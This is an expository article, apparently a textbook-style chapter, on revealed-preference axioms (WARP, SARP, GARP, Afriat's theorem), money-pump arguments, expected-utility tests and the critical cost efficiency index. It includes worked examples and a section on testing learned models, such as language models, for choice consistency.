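# Testing choices for consistency: revealed-preference axioms, inconsistency indices and their use on people and learned models

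## What it means for choices to be consistent

A consistency test checks whether one stable ranking of the options could have produced a record of choices. Someone who takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea fails, because no ranking fits all three choices. The test does not measure whether the ranking is wise. A person who always prefers the duller, worse-paid and more dangerous job passes, provided their choices fit a single ranking. Economists have developed such tests since the late 1930s, mainly to study shoppers. Psychologists have their own tradition of asking people to judge things two at a time. In the 2020s researchers began to run both kinds of test on artificial intelligence systems. The same limit applies there, and Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, warns that a model could satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and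 goals.

### Preference, ranking and utility

A person weakly prefers A to B when she regards A as at least as good as B. If she also weakly prefers B to A, she is indifferent between them; if not, she strictly prefers A to B. These preferences form a ranking if they meet two conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, she weakly prefers at least one to the other. Transitivity requires that if she weakly prefers A to B, and B to C, then she weakly prefers A to C.

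A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for ties. According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a preference over a finite set of options has a utility function exactly when it is complete and transitive. The idea behind the proof is that a complete and transitive preference ranks the options from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and the places can then be numbered. The numbers represent only the order of the options, not amounts of pleasure, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preference as 100, 7 and −4.

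Three choices can be enough to rule out every utility function, even though there are infinitely many. In the drinks example, if each choice expresses a strict preference, a utility function u would need u(tea) > u(coffee) > u(juice) > u(tea), which is impossible because it makes u(tea) larger than itself.

A consistency test needs an assumption under which at least some choices reveal strict preferences. If choosing tea over coffee showed only that tea is at least as good, a person who is indifferent between all drinks could have made any set of choices. A function that gives every drink the same number would then fit every record, and nobody could fail the test. With choices between two options, researchers often just treat the pick as strictly preferred. With shopping, they assume that people would rather have more than less.

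Completeness, on the other hand, mostly goes untested. If preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice, they are automatically complete, since the person has to choose something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If a form requires her to tick one of two boxes, she will tick one, and the form will not record that she has no view, though this may show up later as erratic answers.

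### Budget data and paired comparisons

Almost all the evidence on consistency comes in one of two forms. The first, budget data, records the bundle of goods that someone chose at each of several sets of prices. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and a shopper with $10 buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves. In the first week she could have bought the second basket for $8 and had $2 left for more food. She chose the first basket instead, so economists say it is directly revealed preferred to the second. But in the second week she passed over the first basket, which would also have cost $8. No utility function that rises with the amount of food can account for both purchases.

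Two purchases were enough to show a contradiction in this example, but in longer records a contradiction can run through many baskets. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) excludes all such contradictions. Afriat's theorem guarantees that if a finite record satisfies GARP, some utility function can explain the choices in it. Revealed-preference results therefore apply to the data a researcher can actually collect. Andrews points out that the classical axioms of decision theory cover every comparison an agent could conceivably face, and that some of them, such as continuity, have no content for a finite list of options.

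A paired comparison is a forced choice between two options. Each answer reveals much less than a purchase, which shows that the buyer chose one basket over everything else the money could have bought. But paired comparisons need no prices or divisible goods, so they work for gambles, paintings or paragraphs of text. Five options make only ten pairs, so a researcher can ask the same person about each pair many times and record how often they choose each option.

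Both methods depend on how the researcher describes the options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. If the options are described as "apple" and "nothing", she has reversed her preference. But she was avoiding the rudeness of taking the last fruit, so "the last apple" and "an apple" were different options to her. Describing them separately removes the inconsistency. However, Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that if one may split options as finely as one likes, no sequence of choices is ever inconsistent. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them, so the researcher must judge what people may reasonably care about before the test begins.

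### Samuelson and Thurstone

Nineteenth-century economists largely explained demand by the pleasure that goods give. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should use only rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to build the theory of demand on observed choices alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Under his central rule of consistency, a consumer who picks A when B is available should pick B only when A is not. Observers can record prices and purchases, so this rule, unlike a claim about pleasure, could be shown to fail.

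Most economists kept the method but went on thinking of preferences as something in people's heads, and Samuelson may have drifted back to that view too. Philosophers still argue about whether a preference is a mental state that explains choices or only a description of their pattern. A tester can use the axioms on either view, but a failure will mean something different on each.

Psychologists had started from another problem, the measurement of sensation. In 1927 Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which concerns a single observer who compares stimuli two at a time and may not answer "equal". The law converts the proportion of times the observer judges one stimulus greater than another into a distance on a scale. Thurstone then tried to extend the approach to social values in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, but admitted that this required compromises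 no specialist in sensation would accept.

Such a scale isn't tied to any physical measurement. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called its unit frankly subjective but stressed that the method still provides formal checks of internal consistency. One check is whether distances add up. In the simplest version of the model, an observer who picks A over B 84 percent of the time places A one unit above B. If B beats C equally often, A should be two units above C and beat it about 98 percent of the time. If A wins only 60 percent of those comparisons, the scale is wrong.

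Samuelson's consumer gives the same answer whenever the same question comes up, whereas Thurstone's observer sometimes gives different answers, and that variation is the data. The two lines of work met after the war. *Probabilising the consumer*, a history of this episode, connects 1950s experiments on transitivity and binary choice with the rise of models in which a consumer chooses each option with some probability. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, found that many prominent economists were involved in experimental work on demand between 1930 and 1970.

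### The money pump

Cyclic preferences can't be represented by a utility function, and the best-known argument that they have a further problem is that someone who holds them can be exploited for money. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She walks into a shop with A. The dealer offers her C in exchange for A plus 10 cents, then B for C plus 10 cents, then A for B plus 10 cents, and she accepts each offer. She goes home with the stamp she brought and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades the next day.

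In 1955, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example of this kind, in which a university dean collects a bribe for each swap of job offers. The example works only if the options can be combined with money and the person would always pay some sum, however small, for a swap she wants, no matter how much she has already paid.

The standard reply is that a person who foresees the trades can refuse them. If the collector knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards. If she held B, she would pay to get A, so accepting the second trade would leave her with A and 30 cents down. Declining it would leave her with C and 10 cents down. She prefers C to A, so she will decline. She therefore accepts the first trade, which gets her C for 10 cents, a price she thinks is fair. The pump fails because she stops there.

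Gustafsson accepts this reply and redesigns the pump. The dealer now starts by offering to leave the collector alone with stamp A if she pays him 10 cents. If she refuses, he will offer a free swap of A for B, and if she refuses that too, a free swap of A for C. She knows she would take C at the last step, since she prefers it to A. At the step before, she would take B, since she prefers it to C. So at the start she is choosing between A minus 10 cents and B, and she pays the 10 cents to keep a stamp she already owned, even though she foresaw the later offers.

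One objection is that she could escape by changing her preferences. Gustafsson replies that if she has to give up the cycle to protect herself, the argument has succeeded. That seems right as a point about rationality, but it doesn't affect the empirical question, because a cycle contradicts every utility function whether or not anyone exploits it. For testing, the argument is more useful as the basis for the money pump index, which grades inconsistent choices by how much money a trader could extract from them.

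### Error, change and cycles

Researchers have to infer preferences from the answers people give. If someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, she may still have a consistent ranking and have given one answer that doesn't reflect it, because she misread a label or because the drinks were so close that she more or less guessed. This explanation is easy to give, but it becomes less convincing the more error it requires. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), cite a 1993 analysis that found no support for intransitivity, but only by allowing error rates that could exceed 25 percent.

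She may also have changed her mind. Tastes shift with habit, age and even blood sugar, and someone who ranked tea first in the morning and juice first by the afternoon had a consistent ranking both times. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example in which such shifts look like inconsistency. A student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She always picks the one nearer to the room where she has just taught, which is in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. On any given day she ranks the places by distance, so her choices that day cannot form a cycle. But when the days are combined, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each in 20 meetings out of 30. Because these totals form a cycle, a test of weak stochastic transitivity, which looks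 for cycles in majority choices, would wrongly classify her preferences as inconsistent.

A preference may also really be cyclic. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who prefers less sugar when she cannot taste the difference. She cannot distinguish one lump from two, or two from three, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. This cycle does not come from a mistake or a change of mood, and she would report the same preferences tomorrow.

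Only this last case contradicts the idea that people choose by a ranking. Asking the three questions once cannot distinguish it from the others, but repeating them helps. A careless person gives different answers to the same question, in no particular order. If a person's taste has changed once, her early answers should agree with one another, and so should her late ones. If her preferences are truly cyclic, the same cycle keeps appearing. This is hard to check in shopping records, because the same prices seldom recur and months may pass between purchases.

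### Models that choose

The definitions above do not require the chooser to be a person. Philosophers who think of preferences as states of mind may deny that a machine has any, but they can still interpret its behavior as choosing according to a ranking. A learned model here means a model that is fitted to data and has outputs that can be read as choices or preferences.

A language model, the core of a chat assistant, is a system trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage. A tester can ask it to pick between two options or divide a budget, as one would ask a person. A reward model scores answers by how much people would like them. Developers train it on human comparisons, then use its scores to train language models. If it scores each answer separately, its rankings cannot cycle, because numbers can always be put in order. If it instead reads two answers together and picks the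 better one, its choices may cycle.

A discrete-choice model estimates the probability that someone will pick each option from a short menu, such as car, bus or train, given factors such as fares and travel times. A demand-forecasting model predicts how much of each good people will buy at given prices and incomes. Its predictions for a series of price lists are therefore budget data, and one can test them in the same way as a shopper's purchases.

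Andrews sees a practical advantage in testing language models. The number of comparisons needed for a thorough test grows quickly, and human volunteers soon tire. A tester can easily generate many choice problems for a language model and check that its answers are consistent without knowing the right answer to any of them.

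## The revealed-preference axioms and how they are tested

A researcher tests budget data by comparing what each basket cost with what the shopper's other baskets would have cost at the same prices. On occasion t, the shopper faces prices pₜ and buys basket xₜ. At those prices, a basket x costs pₜ · x, the sum of each price times the quantity in the basket. Researchers rarely know how much she was willing to spend, so they treat what she spent, pₜ · xₜ, as her budget.

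If another of her baskets, xₛ, would have cost no more than xₜ at prices pₜ, then xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ. If xₛ would have cost less, the preference is strict, because she could have bought xₛ and something extra with the money left over. If the two baskets would have cost the same, she may have been indifferent between them.

The test also relies on transitivity to compare bundles indirectly. If x₁ is directly revealed preferred to x₂, and x₂ to x₃, then x₁ is indirectly revealed preferred to x₃, even if she could not have afforded x₃ when she bought x₁.

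### The weak, strong and generalized axioms

Samuelson's rule of 1938 is now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP. Under WARP, if one basket is directly revealed preferred to a second, the second must not be directly and strictly revealed preferred to the first. A researcher can check WARP by comparing purchases two at a time, so a set of purchases can satisfy it and still contain a contradiction that involves three or more of them.

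In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap with the strong axiom, SARP, which rules out cycles of any length. It also treats every affordable basket the shopper passed over as strictly worse than the one she bought, even if the two cost the same. That is too strict for people who are sometimes indifferent. Suppose apples and loaves both cost $1, and a shopper with $10 buys five of each one week, then four apples and six loaves the next. Each basket was affordable when she bought the other, so she violates SARP. But she may care only about the total amount of food, in which case both baskets were as good as anything she could have bought. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that SARP is the right condition for the narrower hypothesis that the shopper has a utility function with exactly one best basket for every budget.

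The generalized axiom, GARP, allows ties. It requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or through a chain, then xₛ is not directly and strictly revealed preferred to xₜ. A cycle is therefore acceptable only if every step in it is a tie. Afriat found this condition in 1967 and called it cyclical consistency. Varian (1982) gave it its current name in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, which showed how to test purchases for consistency, recover the preferences behind them and forecast demand without assuming any formula for utility.

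Any record that satisfies SARP also satisfies GARP, and any record that satisfies GARP also satisfies WARP as defined above. But some authors define WARP more strictly. In *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, for example, Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma count a tie between two different baskets as a violation, so the shopper who bought five of each and then four and six would fail their version of WARP but pass GARP. The difference matters most in experiments with round prices and whole quantities, where ties are common.

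### Running the test

A computer can check GARP in four steps.

1. Build a cost matrix. The entry in row t and column s is the cost of basket s at the prices of occasion t, so the diagonal holds what the shopper actually spent.
2. Build a comparison matrix. Put a 1 in row t and column s if that basket would have cost no more than the diagonal entry in row t, and a 0 if it would have cost more.
3. Fill in the chains. Whenever there is a 1 from t to k and a 1 from k to s, put a 1 from t to s. Mathematicians call the result the transitive closure. Going through each possible middle purchase k once is enough to find every chain.
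4. Search for a contradiction. Look for a 1 from t to s where basket t would have cost strictly less than basket s at the prices of occasion s. If there is no such pair, the record satisfies GARP.

Example A has three purchases of apples and loaves. The first two are the ones made by the shopper whose prices swapped from one week to the next. In the third, each good costs $1, and she buys five of each.

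| Prices (apples, loaves) | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | **10** | 8 | 15 |
| (1, 2) | 8 | **10** | 15 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 6 | **10** |

The numbers in bold are what she spent. In the top two rows, she paid $10 for each basket when the other would have cost $8. This is the contradiction already described, and it violates both WARP and GARP. The third purchase is not involved in the contradiction. It is revealed preferred to the other two, but it would have cost $15 on the earlier occasions, when she spent only $10. Without either one of the first two purchases, her record would be consistent.

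Filling in the chains is the slow part of the calculation. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of purchases under the usual method, but only with the square under a method found by Talla Nobibon and colleagues. Their method sorts the purchases into groups in which a chain leads from every member to every other, then checks whether any comparison inside a group is strict. If one is, it must be part of a cycle, so GARP fails. Either method is instant for 50 purchases. For 10,000, which a tester could collect from a computer model, the usual method takes on the order of a trillion operations and the faster one on the order of a hundred million.

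Real shopping records pose a more basic difficulty. The cost matrix requires the price of every good on every occasion, but shops' scanners record only the prices of what people buy. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) found that in Danish data from 2015, on average 98 percent of the prices required for a household's cost matrix were missing. Earlier researchers mostly dealt with this by adding up purchases over a month and combining thousands of products into a few groups, such as bread or meat. But grouping products this way assumes that a household's preferences among kinds of bread do not depend on what else it buys. If they do, the household may fail the test because of the grouping. In an experiment the researcher sets all the prices, so the problem doesn't arise.

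### A cycle without a contradictory pair

Example B has three goods. At prices (3, 1, 1) the shopper buys (1, 2, 0), at prices (1, 3, 1) she buys (0, 1, 2), and at prices (1, 1, 3) she buys (2, 0, 1).

| Prices | Cost of (1, 2, 0) | Cost of (0, 1, 2) | Cost of (2, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1) | **5** | 3 | 7 |
| (1, 3, 1) | 7 | **5** | 3 |
| (1, 1, 3) | 3 | 7 | **5** |

She spends $5 each time. One of her other two baskets would have cost $3 and the other $7, so each purchase reveals exactly one preference. She prefers (1, 2, 0) to (0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 2) to (2, 0, 1), and (2, 0, 1) to (1, 2, 0). No two of these purchases contradict each other, so she satisfies WARP, but the three preferences form a cycle, so she violates GARP.

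This cannot happen with two goods. Suppose that baskets A, B and C of apples and loaves formed a strict cycle, with A revealed preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, but no two of the choices contradicted each other. We can plot the baskets on a graph with apples on one axis and loaves on the other. One basket's ratio of apples to loaves must lie between those of the other two, or equal one of them. A cycle has no natural starting point, so we can call this basket B.

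The straight line from A to C must cross the ray from the origin through B. When the shopper bought C, she could afford both A and C, and therefore every mixture of them on the line. She could not afford B, because then her choices of B and C would contradict each other. So B must lie beyond the line, farther from the origin. When she bought A, she could not afford C, because then her choices of A and C would contradict each other. Every point on the line therefore cost at least her whole budget, and B, being beyond the line, cost more. But A is revealed preferred to B, which means she could afford B when she bought A. This contradiction rules out the cycle. With three goods the argument fails, because the line from A to C can pass to one side of the ray through B.

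This argument covers cycles of three purchases, but Rose proved in 1958 that with two goods every violation of GARP, however long the cycle, comes with a violation of WARP. An experimenter who offers only two goods therefore cannot tell whether inconsistency comes from incomplete preferences or cyclic ones. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone with complete preferences will satisfy WARP, even if the preferences are cyclic. With three goods, someone with complete but cyclic preferences could pass WARP and fail GARP, as in example B, although none of the paper's subjects did.

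### Afriat's theorem

If a consumer's purchases violate GARP, no utility function that rises with the amount of food can explain them. Samuelson and Houthakker had assumed that the observer knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price. Afriat showed that for a finite list of purchases, GARP is the only condition needed for a utility function of this kind to exist. In Dziewulski and colleagues' version of the theorem, the following four conditions are equivalent.

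1. Some complete and transitive preference explains the purchases, and it is locally non-satiated, which means that for every basket there is a better one arbitrarily close to it.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains the purchases.

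A preference or utility function explains a shopper's purchases if it ranks every basket she bought at least as high as any other basket she could have afforded at the time.

The conditions in the third item are the Afriat inequalities. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, interpret uₜ as the utility of basket t and λₜ as the utility of an extra dollar on that occasion. The inequality limits how much better basket s can be than basket t. If s would have cost $5 more at the prices of occasion t, its utility can be higher by at most 5λₜ. If it would have cost $4 less, its utility must be lower by at least 4λₜ. In example A, (2, 4) would have been $2 cheaper than (4, 2) at the first prices, so it must have lower utility than (4, 2). But (4, 2) would have been $2 cheaper than (2, 4) at the second prices, so it must have lower utility than (2,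 4), and no numbers can satisfy both conditions.

When GARP holds, we can find the utilities and λs by working down from the best purchases. Suppose we keep only the purchases at prices (2, 1) and (1, 1) from example A. The basket (5, 5) is revealed preferred to (4, 2), so we start with (5, 5) and set its utility to 0 and its λ to 1. The basket (4, 2) would have cost $4 less at prices (1, 1), so its utility can be at most −4, and we set it to −4. Its λ must then be large enough to satisfy the opposite inequality. The basket (5, 5) would have cost $5 more than (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), and its utility is 4 higher, so the λ for (4, 2) must be at least 0.8, and we can set it to 1.

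The same steps work for any record that satisfies GARP. Each lower-ranked purchase gets a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities set by the purchases above it, then a λ high enough to satisfy the inequalities in the other direction. Such a λ always exists because the higher-ranked baskets were unaffordable on the lower-ranked occasion. If one had been affordable, there would be a chain in both directions and the two purchases would share a rank. GARP ensures that equal utilities satisfy the inequalities between purchases that share a rank.

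Each purchase now gives a formula, uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ), and the utility of a basket x is the lowest value these formulas give. For a apples and b loaves, the two formulas are a + b − 10 and 2a + b − 14. At prices (2, 1) with $10 to spend, 2a + b is at most 10, so no affordable basket has utility above −4, the utility of (4, 2). At prices (1, 1) with the same budget, a + b is at most 10, so no affordable basket has utility above 0, the utility of (5, 5). A person with this utility function could therefore have made both purchases.

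### What budget data cannot refute

Economists usually assume that a utility function is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, and concave, meaning that the utility of any mixture of two baskets is at least as high as the same mixture of their utilities. If any reasonable utility function explains a finite set of purchases, a continuous and concave one does too, so those purchases cannot prove the two assumptions wrong. This is because the function built from the Afriat inequalities is the lowest of a finite number of straight-line formulas, and any such function is continuous and concave.

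For example, suppose someone hates variety, and her utility from a apples and b loaves is a² + b². This function is not concave, since she would rather have nine apples than five apples and five loaves. Given a budget, she spends everything on whichever good is cheaper. Someone who cares only about the total, a + b, does the same, and that function is concave. Her purchases can never distinguish her from that person, because a straight budget line never gives her a reason to buy the mixed baskets she dislikes. A choice between nine apples and five of each would tell them apart. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that budgets with non-linear prices, such as quantity discounts, can also make a weaker form of concavity testable.

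Choice data can test some mathematical assumptions about utility, including smoothness. Suppose someone buys four apples and four loaves both at prices (1, 2) and at prices (2, 1). Her choices satisfy GARP and SARP. If her utility function were smooth, the rate at which she would trade apples for loaves at that basket would have to equal the ratio of their prices. The two price ratios differ, so her utility function must have a kink there.

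The theorem also assumes that the shopper can always be made a little better off. Without this assumption, a constant utility function would fit any record, as with the drinks that might all be equally good. This is a problem when people do not want as much as possible of something, as with answers on an opinion scale. In *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, Seror (2026) studies surveys in which every question has a "price" and respondents must trade a higher answer on one question against a lower answer on another. Seror assumes that each person has an ideal set of answers, and requires utility to increase in the direction of that ideal at every observed choice. This restriction replaces "more is better" and allows respondents to fail the test.

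Goods that come only in whole units cause a different problem, because a consumer may have no way to spend her change. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with two indivisible goods. A consumer with 3 to spend buys one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). She buys the more expensive good each time, which violates GARP. But if she wants as many units as possible and doesn't care which, both choices were optimal, since she could never afford more than one unit. The problem disappears if she also values something divisible, such as savings, because she would then buy the cheaper good and keep the difference. A tester who offers indivisible goods should therefore let people keep their change.

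### Choices from menus

When someone picks from a list of dishes or job offers, there may be no prices, so researchers can't infer a strict preference from her passing up a cheaper option. They look instead at how her choices change from one menu to another. Amartya Sen proposed two conditions for consistency, alpha and beta. Alpha requires that if she picks salmon from a list of ten dishes, salmon is still among her best options when other dishes are removed. Beta requires that if tea and coffee are both among her best options on a menu, then when more options are added, either both are still among the best or neither is. If the record covers every possible pair and triple of options, these two conditions hold exactly when some complete and transitive ranking explains the choices.

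Alpha and beta can miss contradictions when the record lacks choices from some menus. Someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea violates neither axiom, because none of these menus contains another. Alpha applies only once she also chooses from all three drinks, and then she must violate it, because whichever drink she picks was rejected in one of the pairs.

Marcel Richter's congruence axiom (1966) applies to any collection of menus. An option x is revealed preferred to y if a person chose x when y was available, and strictly revealed preferred if she did not also choose y. Congruence rules out cycles that contain a strict step, as GARP does for baskets, so it detects the cycle among the three drinks from the pairwise choices alone. Richter proved that choices satisfy congruence if and only if there is a ranking for which she chose all the best options on every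 menu and no others.

This result assumes that the researcher sees all the options a person would have been happy to choose. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) observe in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that most theoretical work since Richter has made the same assumption. In practice, people usually name one option. If the researcher treats everything else on the menu as strictly worse, a person who likes tea and coffee equally may seem inconsistent when she picks tea on one occasion and coffee on another. Researchers can avoid the problem by letting people select several options or say they are indifferent. They can also add a small payment to one option, so that choosing the other reveals a strict preference.

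### Sen's objection

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argued that choices alone can never be inconsistent. Unlike two statements, two choices can contradict each other only given some view of what the person is trying to achieve. In one of his examples, an acquaintance invites someone in for tea, and he accepts rather than go home. If the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine, he would have gone home. This violates alpha, since he rejects going home when the only alternative is tea, yet picks it from the longer menu. But he would have learned something about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine, so his behavior isn't confused. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake out of politeness isn't confused either, although her choice between two particular slices depends on whether there is a larger one on the plate.

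The usual reply, as with Erna, the guest who left the last apple, is that the options were described too coarsely, and that "tea with an acquaintance" is a different option from "tea with someone who offers cocaine". Researchers can keep this reply from excusing every failure by deciding on the descriptions before they collect the data.

Another reply is to test the person's rule directly. If the guest never takes the largest slice, the experimenter can remove it from every menu, and her remaining choices should fit a simple preference for more cake. If they don't, politeness was not the explanation. Experimenters can also design menus that give no information about the goods and don't involve manners. Dembo and colleagues had a computer draw 50 budgets at random for each subject, so subjects had no reason to infer anything about the goods from the offers. In a shop, though, a customer may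 take a high price as a sign of quality, so the same wine at $8 and at $30 may not be the same option to her.

None of these replies shows that Sen was wrong. A failed test always means that the person lacks a stable ranking, that the researcher hasn't described the options as the person sees them, or both. In a well-designed experiment, the researcher's description is often reliable enough that a failure counts as evidence against a stable ranking. It is much harder to be sure of the description when the behavior is observed outside the laboratory.

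### Dominance and expected utility

GARP is a weak requirement for choices about risk because it allows some choices that violate dominance. Dominance is the principle that a person should not choose a gamble if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount, and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose an experimenter will flip a fair coin, and a subject can buy tokens that pay out on heads and tokens that pay out on tails. A basket of (4, 2) means four tokens if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. If heads tokens cost 2, tails tokens cost 1, and the subject buys (4, 2), she spends 10. But (2, 4) would have given her the same chances of the same amounts for 8, and she could have spent the remaining 2 on more tokens, which would have left her better off whatever her attitude to risk. Her purchase therefore violates dominance, but it can't violate GARP on its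 own, because GARP only tests whether purchases are consistent with one another.

*A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) extended Afriat's theorem to choices among lotteries, which made it possible to test a whole record for dominance. The test is simple when all the outcomes are equally likely, because respecting dominance then means that the subject doesn't care which outcome pays which amount. For every purchase, the tester adds its mirror image, with the prices and quantities swapped between outcomes in the same way, and checks whether the enlarged record satisfies GARP. The mirror image of buying (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) is buying (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), and together they are the contradictory pair from example A.

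Expected utility theory is more demanding. It assumes that a person multiplies the utility of the money she would receive in each state of the world by that state's probability, adds up the results, and chooses the basket with the highest total. In some experiments subjects are not told the probabilities, and the tester knows neither their beliefs nor their utility functions. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives the exact condition under which a person's purchases fit some beliefs and some utility function that is concave in money, which makes the person averse to risk. This condition is called the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility (SARSEU).

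A record can satisfy GARP and still have no such explanation. For example, a subject buys (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and later, with more money, buys (10, 20) at prices (1, 2). The first time, she bought more of the token for state 1 even though it cost twice as much. If extra money matters less to her the more she has, she would do this only if she thought state 1 was at least twice as likely as state 2. By the same reasoning, she would make the second purchase only if she thought state 2 was at least twice as likely as state 1. No fixed set of beliefs fits both purchases, but they satisfy GARP because she could not have afforded the second basket on the first occasion.

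SARSEU generalizes this reasoning. At the best affordable basket, the probability of a state times the marginal utility of money in it is proportional to the price of its token. The tester lists pairs of payoffs, taken from any purchases and any states, in which the first is larger than the second. Each state must appear as often on the larger side as on the smaller side, and so must each purchase. The tester then divides the price attached to the larger payoff in each pair by the price attached to the smaller one, and multiplies these ratios together. The unknown probabilities and the unknown values of a dollar on each occasion cancel out. SARSEU requires the product to be at most 1 for every such list. In the example, the pairs are 4 over 2 from the first purchase and 20 over 10 from the second, and each has a price ratio of 2. The product is 4, so the record fails.

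There are infinitely many such lists, but Echenique and Saito show that a computer can check them all efficiently by solving a system of linear inequalities. They also give a weaker axiom for people whose need for money depends on the state, such as a farmer who needs more in a drought. Under this axiom, both payoffs in a pair must come from the same state. The subject above passes it, so someone with such needs could have made her purchases. A researcher who runs both tests can learn whether changing needs might explain a failure of the stronger axiom.

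SARSEU applies only to people who are averse to risk, so someone who likes to gamble could maximize expected utility and still fail. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) developed a test without this limitation, called the lattice method. The chosen basket has to be at least as good as every other basket in the budget, and each budget contains infinitely many, so the method checks only a finite grid.

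In their example, a subject chooses (2, 4), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three budgets, and the probabilities of the two states are known. The amounts in these choices, plus zero, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. All ordered pairs of these amounts form a grid of 36 baskets. The tester then looks for six utility numbers, increasing with the amount of money, that give each choice a higher expected utility than the other affordable baskets on the grid. For instance, (1, 6) was affordable when she chose (2, 4), so (2, 4) must have a higher expected utility than (1, 6). Each such comparison is a linear inequality, and a computer can quickly check whether they all have a common solution.

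If there is a solution on the grid, there is one for all amounts of money, roughly because the utility function can stay almost flat after one grid amount and rise steeply just before the next, so baskets that fall between grid points offer almost no advantage. Such a function is not concave, which is why the basic method allows for people who enjoy risk, though a researcher can also require risk aversion. Polisson and colleagues renamed the method Generalized Restriction of Infinite Domains (GRID) in the version published in 2020. It also works when budgets are not straight lines, which makes it possible to calculate the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) for expected utility, a measure of how far a record falls short of the theory.

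## Indices of how badly the axioms are violated

GARP is a pass-or-fail test. A shopper fails whether one purchase is inconsistent by a few cents or she could have saved half her budget every week. Researchers who want to compare people or allow for small mistakes therefore use indices that measure how badly someone violates GARP. Some indices measure the money at stake, and others count the inconsistent choices.

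### The critical cost efficiency index

Afriat introduced the most widely used index in 1973. The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, makes the test more lenient by shrinking every budget by the same proportion. Basket xₜ now counts as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if xₛ would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent:

pₜ · xₛ ≤ e pₜ · xₜ

The preference is strict if xₛ would have cost less than e times the amount spent. The rest of the test is unchanged, and economists call the resulting condition e-GARP. A smaller e leaves fewer comparisons and so fewer possible contradictions. The CCEI is the largest e at which the record passes, or the upper limit of the passing values if there is no largest one.

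In example A, the shopper spent $10 on each of the first two baskets when the other would have cost $8. If e is 0.9, the budgets shrink to $9, which is still more than the other basket cost each time, so the two choices still contradict each other. If e is 0.8, the budgets shrink to $8, exactly what the other basket cost. GARP allows such ties, so the CCEI is 0.8.

Afriat's theorem carries over to the lenient test. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) shows that a record satisfies e-GARP exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ with uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − e xₜ) for every pair of purchases. These numbers again produce a continuous and strictly increasing utility function, which ranks each purchase at least as high as any basket that would have cost at most a fraction e of what she spent. If the CCEI is 0.95,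 some utility function ranks every purchase at least as high as any basket that was more than 5 percent cheaper.

A computer can find the CCEI by binary search. In example A, it tries 0.5 (pass), 0.75 (pass), 0.875 (fail), 0.8125 (fail) and 0.78125 (pass), closing in on 0.8. Each test halves the remaining error, so ten tests bring it below 0.001. The computer can also find the exact value, because the result can change only at values of e where some comparison drops out. Those values are the ratios of what a basket would have cost to what the shopper spent, and in example A the only ones below 1 are 0.8 and 0.6.

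### A separate adjustment for each budget

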